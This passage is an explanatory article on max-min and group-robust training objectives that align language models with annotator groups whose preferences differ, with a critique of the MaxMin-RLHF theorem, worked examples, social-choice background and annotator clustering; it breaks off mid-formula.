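# Max-min and group-robust objectives across multiple reward models for language models

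## How a single reward model averages over people who disagree

Max-min and group-robust objectives are ways of training a language model for people whose preferences differ. Developers normally finish training a model by showing people pairs of its responses, recording which one they prefer, and adjusting the model towards the preferred kind. The usual method, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), pools everyone's choices and fits a single scoring function, the reward model, to them. A max-min objective keeps a separate score for each group of people, or for each quality such as helpfulness or safety, and trains the model to raise whichever score is lowest. *MaxMin-RLHF* (Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues, 2024) takes this idea from the egalitarian rule in social choice theory, the study of how individual preferences combine into a collective decision. The paper argues that when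 people disagree, a single reward model reflects the preferences of whoever supplied most of the data. This is largely right, but the theorem offered in support holds only in a weaker form than the one printed.

### From comparisons to a trained policy

For training purposes a language model is a policy, a rule that gives each response y a probability π(y | x) for each prompt x. Preference data come as triples: a prompt, the response an annotator chose, and the response the annotator turned down. To get from choices to scores, most developers assume the Bradley–Terry model, which goes back to a 1952 paper on paired comparisons. Each response has a hidden reward r(x, y), and the chance that somebody prefers y to y′ depends only on the difference between the two rewards:

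P(y preferred to y′ | x) = σ(r(x, y) − r(x, y′)), where σ(t) = 1 / (1 + e^(−t))

Equal rewards give a coin flip, a difference of 1 gives 73%, and a difference of 2 gives 88%. A reward model is a neural network that learns such rewards from data, by minimizing the average over all comparisons of

−log σ(r(x, chosen) − r(x, rejected))

which is the ordinary loss for predicting a yes-or-no outcome. Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026), in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, point out that adding a constant to every reward leaves this loss unchanged. Comparisons therefore fix differences between rewards and never their absolute level, which becomes a nuisance as soon as anybody wants to compare one group's reward with another's.

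The next step trains the policy against the reward model. It starts from a reference model π_ref, usually a model that has already learned to imitate good example answers, and looks for the policy that maximizes

E[r(x, y)] − β KL(π ‖ π_ref)

The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far the policy has moved from the reference model, and β sets how strongly the objective penalizes that movement. Without this KL penalty, the policy would drift towards odd text that the reward model overrates. The optimal policy has a closed form in which π(y | x) is proportional to π_ref(y | x) · exp(r(x, y)/β). A small β makes the exponent large, so modest differences in reward become large differences in probability.

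Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains the policy directly on the comparisons, without a separate reward model. It does this by rearranging the closed form to express the reward in terms of the policy's own probabilities. Tsoi and Dönmez (2026), in *Which Objectives Need a Dial?*, write the loss as −log σ(β d), where d is the policy's log-odds of the chosen over the rejected response minus the reference model's log-odds for the same pair. DPO keeps the Bradley–Terry assumption, and a developer who trains on everyone's comparisons together still pools them, as when training a single reward model.

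Some developers train several reward models, one per quality or one per group. The simplest way to combine them is a weighted-sum objective, which fixes the weights in advance and maximizes the weighted sum of the rewards minus the KL penalty. One justification for this is a 1955 theorem by the economist John Harsanyi, which *The Sign Estimator* (2025) gives as background. If individuals and society both obey the standard axioms of expected utility, if society treats people symmetrically, and if society is indifferent between two prospects whenever every individual is, then society has to rank prospects by the sum of individual utilities. The drawback is that the weighted sum can rise even when the reward for one group or quality falls.

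How much the weights matter depends a good deal on the data. Tsoi and Dönmez counted how often two qualities favour different responses within the same pair. In HelpSteer, a dataset scored by people, helpfulness and correctness conflicted on 2.7% of pairs, and every weighting they trained improved both. Helpfulness and brevity conflicted on 77.4%, and in their main setting no weighting improved both. This suggests that the weights matter more when the qualities conflict often, but they ran each weighting only once, and the same measurement failed to predict results on data that GPT-4 had scored.

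### What the pooled fit recovers

Suppose the annotators fall into groups, and group u supplies a share η(u) of the comparisons and prefers y to y′ with probability p_u. The reward model has no access to the group labels. In the pooled data y wins with frequency

p_pool = Σ η(u) · p_u

and since the loss rewards matching the frequencies in the data, this mixture is what a flexible enough reward model learns. Chakraborty and colleagues call it implicit averaging: nobody chose the weights η(u), which are simply the shares in which the comparisons arrived.

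Suppose 80% of people choose a plain explanation over a technical one with probability 0.9, and the other 20% do so with probability 0.2. The pooled frequency of choosing the plain one is 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.76. To reproduce it, the reward model must score the plain explanation higher by log(0.76/0.24), about 1.15. This matches neither the majority's reward gap of 2.20 nor the minority's of −1.39, and it also differs from their weighted average, 1.48. Pooling averages probabilities, which differs from averaging rewards because the sigmoid σ is nonlinear. Harsanyi's argument for adding up utilities therefore doesn't carry over to the pooled reward model without further work.

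At this stage the minority still has some influence, since technical explanations win 24% of the pooled comparisons. Policy training removes nearly all of it. With β = 0.1 and a reference model that finds both responses equally likely, the trained policy's odds of giving the majority's preferred response are (0.76/0.24) to the tenth power, or roughly 100,000 to 1. *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment* (Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) proves the general version for two responses, showing that the best policy is proportional to π_ref · p^(1/β), where p is the share of the population that prefers the response. The paper puts typical values of β between 0.01 and 0.1, so p is raised to a power between 10 and 100. In its example, 80% of people prefer one response, and the policy produces it 99.9999% of the time.

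With three or more responses, a single Bradley–Terry model may fit the pooled preferences only approximately, because its odds must multiply along a chain. If A beats B at 3 to 1 and B beats C at 2 to 1, then A must beat C at 6 to 1. Each group's odds can follow this rule even when the mixture's odds do not. Pukdee and colleagues show that training then settles on the Bradley–Terry model closest to the mixture in KL divergence, with each pair weighted by how often it appears in the data. The fitted model therefore also depends on which pairs people are shown.

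Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) prove in *Distributional Preference Learning* that the learned reward ranks responses by Borda count, meaning a response's average chance of beating the others. The proof assumes that every pair of responses is equally likely to be compared and that the reward function can take any shape. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) mentions one of the well-known defects of Borda count as a voting rule, which is that it can fail to select an option that would beat every other option head to head.

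A comparison also records which response a person picked, but not how much the choice mattered. Siththaranjan and colleagues illustrate this with a college-admissions chatbot whose customers are mostly well off. Most of them would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a US aid programme for low-income students, so training makes the chatbot mention it less. The majority gains slightly, but poorer students lose information they need to work out whether they can afford college.

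### The impossibility theorem and what its proof supports

Chakraborty and colleagues turn the complaint into a theorem. They define the diversity between two groups as the total variation distance between their preference distributions. For a single pair of responses, that is just the difference between the two groups' probabilities, 0.7 in the example above. They also assume that a reward is a linear function of some features of the prompt and response, with parameter vector φ and feature vectors no longer than D. Their Lemma 1 then bounds how far the pooled parameters must lie from the parameters that fit group u alone:

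‖φ_pool − φ_u‖ ≥ ε(1 − η(u)) / (4D)

Here ε is the diversity between group u and some comparison group j, minus the largest diversity between j and any group other than u. The proof uses the triangle inequality to show that the mixture is at least ε(1 − η(u)) away from group u's own probabilities. Bradley–Terry probabilities can't change by more than 4D per unit of movement in φ, so distant probabilities imply distant parameters. With only two groups, ε is the distance between them, and the bound on the mixture's distance from each group is exact. That distance is 0.7 × 0.8 = 0.56 for the minority (from 0.2 to 0.76) and 0.7 × 0.2 = 0.14 for the majority.

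The lemma assumes unlimited data, linear rewards and a mixture that one Bradley–Terry model can represent. The last condition often fails with three or more responses. The lemma also requires ε to be positive. If three groups prefer a response with probabilities 0.1, 0.5 and 0.9, ε is negative for the middle group whichever comparison group one picks, so the lemma does not apply to that group, however small it is. In the appendix, Chakraborty and colleagues identify "the minority" by its distance from the other groups, not by its size.

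Theorem 1 carries the mismatch over to the policy. Write F_u(π) for the KL-penalized objective with group u's own reward, and π_u for the policy that maximizes it. The alignment gap is F_u(π_u) − F_u(π_pool), or how much group u loses because training used the pooled reward. The printed theorem is

gap ≥ λ / (64 β² L) × ε(1 − η(u)) / D²

where λ is the smallest eigenvalue of a matrix built from the features and L limits how fast the logarithm of the policy can change.

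The appendix does not support this formula. The second-to-last line of the proof bounds the gap by λ/(4β²L) times the *square* of the reward mismatch. Substituting Lemma 1 should square the whole fraction, and in the final line the denominator is squared but the numerator isn't. The argument as given yields

gap ≥ λ / (64 β² L) × [ε(1 − η(u))]² / D²

Since ε(1 − η(u)) is less than one, the corrected bound is lower. In the example, the factor drops from 0.56 to 0.31 for the minority and from 0.14 to 0.02 for the majority, so the printed version overstates the bound most, in proportion, for groups that differ little from the pool.

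The theorem's constants also look doubtful, so it would be unwise to plug numbers into it. One step treats the objective as strongly concave with constant 1, but a KL penalty of strength β would give β. Another step goes from probabilities to log-probabilities and uses L where the inequality requires L². A third drops the normalizing terms of the two policies, even though rewards that differ only by a constant produce identical policies.

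The qualitative claim survives, and a shorter route leads to it. Substituting the closed form for π_u into F_u gives, for any policy π whatever,

F_u(π_u) − F_u(π) = β KL(π ‖ π_u)

so a group loses nothing only if the policy is exactly the one it would have chosen for itself. In the worked example with β = 0.1, the pooled policy costs the minority about 1.39, practically its entire reward difference between the two explanations. It costs the majority about 0.00001.

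The same identity holds for every policy, including whatever a max-min objective would produce. A policy that flips a coin between the two explanations leaves a gap of about 0.62 for the minority and 1.03 for the majority. As long as two groups have different best policies and the model answers everyone alike, at least one gap remains, and only a policy that conditions on who is asking could close both. Although it is called an "impossibility" result, Theorem 1 only bounds the loss under one particular training rule and doesn't rank that rule against any other. It does show that pooling distributes losses by share of the data, with the factor 1 − η(u) growing as a group shrinks. Whether that is a bad way to distribute them is an ethical question outside the theorem's scope.

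A later paper, *MiCRo* (Shen, Yao and colleagues, 2025), gives the statistical half stronger support. It shows that if every group has at least some minimum share of the annotators on every prompt, the prediction loss of any single Bradley–Terry model stays above a floor. This floor rises with the variance between the groups' average preference probabilities. The result doesn't require linear features, but it concerns prediction, and part of the floor comes from not knowing who is choosing. In the two-explanation example, the pooled model predicts the pooled frequency perfectly and still gets each group wrong.

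### Reward-model accuracy as one group shrinks

Chakraborty and colleagues also measured this effect, using GPT-4 to simulate two groups of annotators. One group preferred responses that an elementary-school pupil could easily understand, and the other preferred responses that only a PhD student in the field could follow. They then trained a single reward model on the two groups' data, mixed in different ratios, and tested it on each group separately. The table gives the share of comparisons it predicted correctly, where 0.5 is chance. The last column, calculated here from their figures, averages the two groups' accuracies, weighted by each group's share of the data.

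| Ratio of groups | Majority | Minority | Plain mean | Weighted by share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1:1 | 0.668 | 0.704 | 0.686 | 0.686 |
| 2:1 | 0.728 | 0.488 | 0.608 | 0.648 |
| 6:1 | 0.724 | 0.452 | 0.588 | 0.685 |
| 10:1 | 0.716 | 0.420 | 0.568 | 0.689 |

Most of the drop in the reward model's accuracy for the minority occurs between equal groups and a 2:1 split, where it falls from 0.704 to just under chance (0.5). Going on to 10:1 lowers it by another 0.068. When accuracy is below 0.5, a policy trained on the reward model will tend to move away from what minority users want.

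A developer who tested the 10:1 model on a random sample of the same annotators would measure about 0.69 (the weighted column), as good as with equal groups, and would see no problem. *MixDPO* (2026) similarly observes that aggregate alignment metrics can hide differences between subgroups because frequent kinds of comparison dominate the metrics.

Averaging may not fully explain these results. A single model can match only one group's preference when the two groups disagree, and changing their ratio shouldn't matter when they agree. If both groups judged similar pairs with similar consistency, the majority should therefore gain about as much as the minority loses, but the majority gained 0.048 while the minority lost 0.284. Perhaps the simulated majority was less consistent on the contested pairs, or the lopsided data made the reward model worse overall. The experiment can't distinguish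 between these explanations. The table also has no error bars, and the annotations came from a language model given nearly opposite instructions for the two groups, which probably created sharper conflict than most real groups would show.

The smaller experiment, in which GPT-2 wrote film reviews, is in one respect stronger evidence against using a single pooled reward, because the two groups' preferences were compatible. Of the simulated annotators, 80% wanted positive sentiment and didn't care about length, while 20% wanted short reviews and didn't care about sentiment. Short, positive reviews would have satisfied both groups, but training on the pooled reward produced reviews that were very positive and too long for the minority.

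### Whether real people differ by group

Averaging over annotators would matter little if they mostly agreed or if their disagreements were noise, and some of the disagreements are noise. Slocum and colleagues put the rate of disagreement between raters at 37% in HH-RLHF, a set of helpfulness and harmlessness comparisons from Anthropic, and cite work that attributes much of it to random error. When disagreement is random error, siding with the majority is a sensible way to clean up the data, and protecting the minority would mean protecting mistakes. A group-based method needs disagreement that follows some stable difference between people.

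Researchers began documenting such differences before max-min training existed. Chakraborty and colleagues cite a 2023 study by Santurkar and others that compared the opinions expressed by language models with those of 60 US demographic groups and found substantial misalignment. They also cite DICES, a dataset from the same year that shows how people differ when judging chatbot safety. PRISM, released in 2024, includes demographically balanced annotators, conversations about values, and feedback that researchers can trace to individual participant profiles.

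*Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs* (Petrova, Gordon and Blindow, 2026) provides the largest recent evidence by demographic group. In the study, 23,404 people in the US and the UK talked with two anonymous models at a time, out of 28, and said which they preferred. A model's rank within an age group differed from its overall rank by 2.8 places on average. The average difference was 1.5 places for groups defined by political affiliation and 1.3 for ethnic groups. Mistral's Magistral Medium came first among Americans aged 18 to 34 and fifth among those over 55. In the UK, it fell from second to tenth between the same age groups.

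These differences are real but modest. Petrova and colleagues report that many of the lower-ranked models are statistically indistinguishable, so some of the movement in rank must be noise. One model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, led the overall table comfortably. Participants also picked their own topics, so older and younger people may have been rating answers to different questions. All three researchers work at Prolific, the company that supplied the participants. The study shows that age is a better first guess than ethnicity or party for where preferences diverge, but not that any groups want opposite things, as GPT-4's pupils and PhD students did.

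Disagreement is sharper in studies designed to find it. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 15,000 people, using nationally representative samples from the US, France, Italy, Brazil and India. Participants chose among four responses to everyday requests. The researchers had selected three of the responses by hand to differ on a known dimension of values, such as traditional against secular, or physical and economic security against self-expression. In every country, most people were near the middle of these dimensions, but a substantial share fell clearly into each of the four corners they form. Nationality alone would therefore be a poor way to sort people into groups that share one reward function, and averaging within each country would hide much of the disagreement.

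Zhang and colleagues then ran 21 language models on the same prompts. The English responses clustered on the secular and self-expressive side, in a region that held only 41% of the human preference scores. The figure depends on GPT-4o's labels for the values each response expressed. These labels matched the hand labels 80 to 91% of the time.

That bunching causes trouble before any averaging starts, because developers usually sample the responses for a comparison from models. In 60 to 80% of cases, none of the four sampled responses leaned traditional, or none leaned towards security. *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026) makes the general point that people can't choose a viewpoint that is missing from their options. When Zhang and colleagues trained models on PRISM's original responses, four standard alignment methods all learned these preferences poorly. All four did much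 better when the researchers prompted a model to write four responses reflecting diverse values and used those as the candidates. A method that gives each group its own reward model has the same limit, since it can only separate people on questions where the data offered them a real choice.

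## The max-min objective and the policy it selects

Once every group has its own reward model, a developer still needs a rule for turning several scores into one policy. Write

R_u(π) = E[r_u(x, y)]

for group u's expected reward, averaged over the prompts x that users send and the responses y that the policy gives. Chakraborty and colleagues choose the policy that maximizes

min over u of R_u(π) − β KL(π ‖ π_ref)

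where the KL divergence is also an average over prompts. The penalty is the same for every group, so it doesn't matter whether it stands inside or outside the minimum.

This formula does not include group size, so the group with the lowest expected reward determines the objective whether it supplied 1% or 99% of the comparisons. *Provable Pluralistic Alignment* (Zhong, Gao and colleagues, 2024) analyses the same minimum and describes equal weighting of the parties as a modelling and normative choice.

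### The egalitarian rule

In social choice theory, the egalitarian rule selects the option under which the worst-off person has the highest utility. The philosopher John Rawls's difference principle, from *A Theory of Justice* (1971), is based on how much the least advantaged have of what he called social primary goods, such as rights, opportunities and income, rather than on their utility. People often credit the egalitarian rule to Rawls, but Sen (1979) points out in *Equality of What?* that he did not hold it.

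The utility version of max-min owes a good deal to Amartya Sen. *Rawls' influence and counter-influence on Sen* (Gilardone, 2011) traces it through his papers of the 1970s, including a 1974 paper on how to divide a cake. In that paper, Sen asked when income should be transferred from one person to another. A utilitarian approves the transfer if the recipient gains more than the giver loses. Under max-min, it is enough that the recipient is the worst-off person and the giver is better off.

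Max-min training applies the max-min rule to groups, and each group's reward model blends the preferences of its members. The objective therefore gives no priority to a badly served person in a well-served group. This focus on groups brings max-min training closer to Rawls in one respect. Tungodden and Vallentyne (2006) note in *Who are the least advantaged?* that Rawls gave priority to the total or average benefits of a least advantaged group, which included more than the very worst-off individuals. But a reward learned from comparisons is not a primary good, so anyone who defends max-min training by appeal to Rawls still has to argue that reward is the right thing to compare.

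### From a minimum to a set of weights

The minimum is awkward to maximize directly, because the lowest group can change whenever the policy does. The usual remedy starts from the fact that the smallest number in a list is also the smallest weighted average of the list, obtained by putting all the weight on that number. So

min over u of R_u(π) = min over λ of Σ λ_u R_u(π)

where the group weights λ_u are non-negative and sum to one. The problem now resembles a game in which one player picks the policy and an opponent then picks the weights that make it look worst.

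*MPO* (Wang, Gui and colleagues, 2025) applies Maurice Sion's 1958 minimax theorem to max-min training to show that the order in which the policy and the reward weights are chosen makes no difference. The theorem's conditions hold because any mixture of two policies is a policy, any mixture of two sets of weights is a set of weights, and the penalized objective is linear in the weights and concave in the policy. These conditions hold for the set of all possible policies, but a particular neural network can represent only some of those policies, and the objective is not concave in the network's parameters. The results below therefore describe the ideal solution and don't guarantee that training will reach it.

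With the order swapped, the developer first solves for the best policy at fixed weights. A weighted sum of rewards is itself a reward, so the closed form for ordinary RLHF applies:

π_λ(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) · exp(Σ λ_u r_u(x, y) / β) / Z(x, λ)

Here Z(x, λ) is the number that makes the probabilities for prompt x sum to one. Substituting this policy back into the objective leaves β E[log Z(x, λ)], and the remaining task, the dual problem, is to choose the weights that minimize

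β E[log Σ_y π_ref(y | x) · exp(Σ_u λ_u r_u(x, y) / β)]

The dual has one unknown per group instead of one per prompt-response pair. It is convex in λ, so any local minimum is global. Its derivative with respect to λ_u is R_u(π_λ), group u's expected reward under the current policy. Moving weight from a group with a high expected reward to a group with a low one therefore lowers the dual, and training algorithms exploit this.

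The best policy for the dual's weights also solves the original problem. *Provably Mitigating Overoptimization in RLHF* (2024) and *Sail into the Headwind* (2024) prove this for a worst case over possible reward functions, and the argument carries over to groups. Let π̂ be a max-min policy and λ* the weights that minimize the dual. The two problems have the same optimal value, which is only possible if π̂ is a best policy for λ*. The KL penalty makes the best policy for any given weights unique, so π̂ and π_λ* must be the same. This determines the policy only for prompts with positive probability, as *Sail into the Headwind* states explicitly.

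Since λ* also minimizes the weighted average of the groups' rewards under this policy, it can't put weight on a group above the minimum. Every group with positive weight therefore has the minimum expected reward, and every other group has at least that much. *The Max-Min Formulation of Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (Park, Byeon and colleagues, 2024) uses an "equalizer rule" to place the solution for two objectives on the line where both have equal returns. This is correct when each objective can gain at the other's expense, but it fails if one objective has the higher return even under the policy that is best for the other.

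A weight of zero can thus mean that the reward for a group or quality is already high enough without it. When Wang and colleagues applied the method to helpfulness, harmlessness and humour with β = 0.1, the weight on humour fell to about zero. They attribute this to the policy trained for harmlessness already scoring well on the humour reward. But GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, acting as judges, preferred that policy's humour to the reference model's in only 46.3% of the comparisons that produced a winner. The weights depend on the reward scores, so they can mislead when those scores don't match judged quality.

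### Three responses and two groups

In this example, one prompt has three possible responses. Group 1 contains 80% of the users, the reference model gives each response a probability of one third, and β is 0.1.

| Response | Reward for group 1 | Reward for group 2 |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0 |
| B | 0 | 1 |
| C | 0.6 | 0.6 |

Suppose the developer weights the groups by size. The combined rewards are 0.8 for A, 0.2 for B and 0.6 for C. Dividing by β gives 8, 2 and 6, whose exponentials are about 2,981, 7 and 403. The policy therefore answers A 88% of the time, C 12% and B almost never. The next table compares this policy with those produced by two other choices of weights.

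| Weights (group 1 / group 2) | Probability of A, B, C | Expected reward, group 1 | Expected reward, group 2 | 80/20 average | Value of the dual |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 / 0.2 | 0.88, 0.00, 0.12 | 0.95 | 0.07 | 0.77 | 0.70 |
| 0.6 / 0.4 | 0.47, 0.06, 0.47 | 0.75 | 0.34 | 0.67 | 0.57 |
| 0.5 / 0.5 | 0.21, 0.21, 0.58 | 0.56 | 0.56 | 0.56 | 0.55 |

The dual is lowest at equal weights, so the last row is the max-min policy. Compared with the first row, group 2 gains 0.48 and group 1 loses 0.39. Because group 1 is four times as large, the average reward per user falls from 0.77 to 0.56.

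Both groups also get less than the 0.6 they would have from C alone, because the KL penalty keeps 42% of the probability on A and B. The untrained reference model already gives each group 0.53, so max-min training adds very little here. With β = 0.01, the policy would answer C almost every time.

Wang and colleagues show that, because the weights sum to one, the closed form for π_λ can also be written as a normalized product of the policies each group would choose for itself, with each policy raised to the power of its group's weight. In the example, each group's own policy gives its favourite response 98% of the time and C just under 2%. Averaging the two policies' probabilities would leave C at just under 2%. The product raises it to 58%, because A and B each have a probability close to zero in one of the two policies, which makes their products small.

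### How this differs from a weighted sum

A developer who had fixed the weights at 0.5 and 0.5 from the start would have trained the same policy. With a KL penalty, the max-min policy is always the best policy for some weighted sum, so max-min can't produce a policy that weighted sums can't. It does provide a way to choose the weights from the rewards, the reference model and β. Park and colleagues point out that sensible-looking weights chosen beforehand can leave one objective with a very low return, depending on which combinations of returns are achievable, which the developer doesn't know in advance.

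Small changes in the weights can have a large effect. In the example, raising the weight on group 1 from 0.5 to 0.6 lowers group 2's expected reward from 0.56 to 0.34. The weights are equal in the example because the rewards are symmetric, but equal weights are not generally the solution. When Wang and colleagues trained models to write short, positive film reviews, the weight on positive sentiment settled at 0.386. They also tested six fixed weights, from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.2, and all six did worse on the max-min objective. They had first put the two rewards on a common scale, and that choice affects the weights.

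### Compromises and lotteries

Without the KL penalty, the max-min objective selects the policy that always answers C. The lower of the two groups' rewards can't exceed their average, which is 0.5 for A or B and 0.6 for C. The highest possible minimum is therefore 0.6, and only always answering C achieves it. The weighted sum with 80/20 weights would instead select the policy that always answers A, which gives group 1 a reward of 1 and group 2 a reward of 0.

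Now let C be worth only 0.3 to each group. Any probability on C lowers the groups' average expected reward below 0.5, so the best policy answers A half the time and B half the time, giving each group an expected reward of 0.5. The objective depends only on expected rewards, so it treats a guaranteed 0.5 as no better than an even chance of 1 or 0. That equivalence may be hard to accept if every user receives either a perfect answer or a useless one.

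Zhong and colleagues use a similar example to argue for keeping the groups' labels. They report that the egalitarian rule selects a compromise worth exactly 0.5 to both parties. But if policies can randomize, a coin flip between the two extremes also gives both parties 0.5, so it ties with the compromise under the rule. Their analysis of learned rewards considers only deterministic policies, which excludes the coin flip. This exclusion matters because language models normally sample their responses.

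Lotteries also cause a problem for methods that find the weights and then train on the weighted sum, because without a penalty the correct weights don't determine the policy. Park and colleagues give an example with three actions, whose rewards on two objectives are (3, 0), (0, 3) and (1, 1). The correct weights are one half each, which gives the first two actions the same weighted sum of 1.5. A learner that maximizes this sum may then choose the first action every time, so that the second objective's reward is always 0.

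To fix this, Park and colleagues add an entropy bonus, which rewards spreading probability over several actions. With a uniform reference model, this bonus is the same as a KL penalty apart from a constant. In the three-response example with C worth 0.3 and β = 0.1, equal weights now give exactly one policy, which answers A and B 47% of the time each and C 6%. Each group's expected reward is 0.49. So the KL penalty also makes it possible to recover the max-min policy from its weights.

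### Averaging before or after taking the minimum

Both Chakraborty and colleagues and Zhong and colleagues average each group's reward over all prompts before they compare the groups. A developer could instead find the lowest group separately for each prompt, or even for each response, and average afterwards. For any policy, the three scores come in a fixed order:

min_u E_x E_y[r_u] ≥ E_x[min_u E_y[r_u]] ≥ E_x E_y[min_u r_u]

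The first inequality holds because the lowest reward on each prompt is at most the reward for the group that is worst off overall, so the average of the lowest rewards can't exceed that group's average. The same reasoning, applied to the responses to one prompt, gives the second inequality.

Averaging rewards over prompts before taking the minimum lets a group make up on one prompt for what it loses on another. Suppose that two prompts are equally common and each has two responses, A and B. On the first prompt, A is worth 1 to group 1 and nothing to group 2, while B is worth 0.2 to group 2 and nothing to group 1. On the second prompt, B is worth 1 to group 2 and nothing to group 1, while A is worth 0.2 to group 1 and nothing to group 2. Without a KL penalty, the ordinary max-min policy answers A to the first prompt and B to the second, so each group gets its preferred response where it has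 more at stake and averages 0.5. If the minimum is taken on each prompt instead, a gain on one prompt can't offset a loss on the other. The policy must then keep the groups' rewards equal on each prompt, so it gives the response preferred by the group with less at stake five times out of six, and both groups average 0.17.

Here the stricter rule leaves everyone worse off, and such exchanges should be common across thousands of varied prompts. But averages can also hide failures that gains elsewhere don't make up for. A chatbot that never tells students about the Pell Grant might still score well on average for them because it answers their questions about accommodation well. Averaging over prompts first is defensible only if the rewards reflect how much each prompt matters, and preference comparisons capture that poorly.

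The ordinary objective uses one set of group weights for all prompts, whereas the per-prompt version finds a separate set for each. Taking the minimum for each response is simpler, because min_u r_u(x, y) is a single reward that works in ordinary RLHF. However, it gives no credit for randomizing between responses that favor different groups. Suppose response C scores 0.3, while A and B both score zero because each gives some group zero reward. Without a KL penalty, the policy always answers C, although each group would expect a reward of 0.5 from an even lottery between A and B.

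### Ties and the leximin refinement

A max-min policy is weakly Pareto efficient, which means that no other policy improves the outcome for every group. Such a policy would have a higher minimum. Without a KL penalty, though, another policy may help some groups and harm none.

Suppose a prompt has only two possible responses, C, worth 0.6 to both groups, and D, worth 0.9 to group 1 and 0.6 to group 2. Every mixture of the two has a minimum of 0.6, so the max-min objective doesn't distinguish between them, even though D is better for group 1 and no worse for group 2. Ties like this occur only when the policy can't trade some of the better-off group's surplus for a gain to the worst-off group. If B, worth 0 to group 1 and 1 to group 2, were also available, the policy could answer D 77% of the time and B 23%, and both groups would average 0.69.

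The leximin rule breaks such ties. Sen defines it as first comparing the worst-off people in two situations. If they are equally well off, the rule compares the second worst-off, then the third, and so on up to the best-off. Two situations are equally good only if they match at every rank. Leximin therefore chooses D over C. It also ranks every pair of unequal distributions, which a demand for equality alone does not do.

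Adding a KL penalty breaks the tie but does not select the leximin policy. With a reference model that gives C and D equal probability, group 2's expected reward is 0.6 under every policy, so moving away from the reference only adds to the penalty. The max-min policy is therefore the reference model itself, which gives group 1 an expected reward of 0.75. Always answering D would raise that to 0.9, but the penalty of about 0.07 would lower the penalized minimum. Applying leximin to the penalized scores would not change the result, because the max-min policy is already unique.

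The objective of Chakraborty and colleagues does not include the refinement, so a developer who wants it has to add a second step. One version holds group 2's expected reward at 0.6 and maximizes group 1's expected reward minus the KL penalty. With β = 0.1, the policy would answer D 95% of the time, and group 1's expected reward would be 0.89.

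## Learning a reward model for each group

The max-min objective takes each group's reward r_u as given, but developers have to learn it from comparisons. If they know which group each annotator belongs to, they can fit an ordinary Bradley–Terry reward model to each group's comparisons. Otherwise they have to infer the groups from the annotators' choices. In both cases, the group that most needs protection may have supplied so few comparisons that its reward model is badly wrong.

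### Known labels and hidden groups

Group labels make it simple to fit a reward model for each group, and *SharedRep-RLHF* (Mukherjee, Bullo and Gündüz, 2026) assumes throughout its analysis that the developer has them. But a label such as nationality helps only if people who share it also have similar preferences.

To infer hidden groups, a developer needs some information about who made each comparison. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2025) proves that, with two or more types of user, comparisons without annotator information aren't enough to determine how responses rank by average reward. For example, if 80% of people prefer the plain explanation from the first section by a reward gap of 2.20 and 20% prefer the technical one by 1.39, the plain one wins 76% of pooled comparisons and has the higher average reward. If the gaps were 2.94 and 15, the plain one would still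 win 76%, but the technical one would have the higher average reward.

Recording who made each choice provides evidence of groups because one person's choices tend to be correlated when groups exist. If everyone judges two such pairs, 66% of people choose the plain explanation both times (0.8 × 0.9² + 0.2 × 0.2²), compared with 58% if there were no groups and everyone chose it with probability 0.76.

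### Sorting annotators by their choices

Chakraborty and colleagues infer the groups with a form of expectation-maximization, a standard method for fitting models when part of the data is hidden. The developer decides how many groups there are and starts with one pretrained reward model for each. The procedure then repeats two steps until it converges:

1. For each annotator, calculate how probable all of that person's choices are under each reward model, by multiplying the Bradley–Terry probabilities of the individual choices. Assign the person to the reward model with the highest product.
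2. Refit each reward model, using the usual loss, on the comparisons made by the people assigned to it.

Suppose the first of two reward models currently gives the plain explanation a 0.9 chance of winning and the second gives it 0.2. If someone has chosen the plain explanation twice and the technical one once, the likelihood of those choices is 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.081 under the first model and 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.032 under the second. The procedure assigns this person entirely to the first model, which gives the higher likelihood.

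Textbook expectation-maximization would use the person's comparisons in both models. With group shares of 80% and 20%, it would give them a weight of 0.91 in the majority's model and 0.09 in the minority's. *Users as Annotators* (2025) summarizes theory showing that, in the textbook version, the likelihood of the data never falls from one round to the next and that, under mild conditions, the procedure converges to a stationary point. That point may not be the best fit, so the result can depend on the starting models. The all-or-nothing version has the same weakness.

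Chakraborty and colleagues tested the procedure on three datasets, each mixing two groups of users simulated by GPT-4. Each group had 30 users for training and 10 for testing. After four iterations, the procedure had put every user in the right group on all three datasets.

This was an easy test. There were only two groups, they were equal in size, and the procedure was given the number of groups. On at least one dataset, the two groups also had nearly opposite instructions. The equal sizes matter most because the method is meant to help minorities. When one group is small, both reward models could end up fitting parts of the majority, with each minority member assigned to whichever model fits them better.

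The test also doesn't show how to choose the number of groups. Adding a reward model never worsens the best achievable fit to the training data, so a developer would have to check whether the extra model improves predictions on held-out comparisons.

The procedure also has to assign people who fit no group to one, and their comparisons then distort the reward model of the nearest group. A person may agree with one group about cooking and with another about politics. Shen and colleagues allow for this by modelling the data as a mixture of Bradley–Terry models whose weights depend on the prompt.

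Having few comparisons per person would cause more serious trouble. If everyone judged a single pair, the procedure would put the people who chose the plain explanation in one group and those who chose the technical one in the other. A third of the "technical" group would then be majority members who happened to choose differently that time. The refitted models would also exaggerate each group's preference, because all its members would have made the same choice. The procedure would split people this way even if the population had no groups.

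More comparisons per person solve the problem, but a developer needs more of them when the groups' preferences are closer together. With five comparisons per person and correct reward models, the procedure would misplace about 1% of the majority and 6% of the minority in the example. If the two groups instead chose the plain explanation with probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4, it would misplace 32% of people, and getting below 5% would take about 65 comparisons per person. Petrova and colleagues found differences between age groups among real users that look more like this milder case.

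### Why small groups get poor reward models

Even perfect labels leave a small group with little data. Mukherjee and colleagues quantify the problem with a 2023 result by Zhu, Jordan and Jiao. Assume again that rewards are linear, with d known features and parameter vector φ_u for group u, and that the group supplied N_u comparisons. With probability at least 1 − δ, the fitted parameters satisfy

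‖φ̂_u − φ_u‖ ≤ C √( (d + log(1/δ)) / (γ² N_u) + λ b² )

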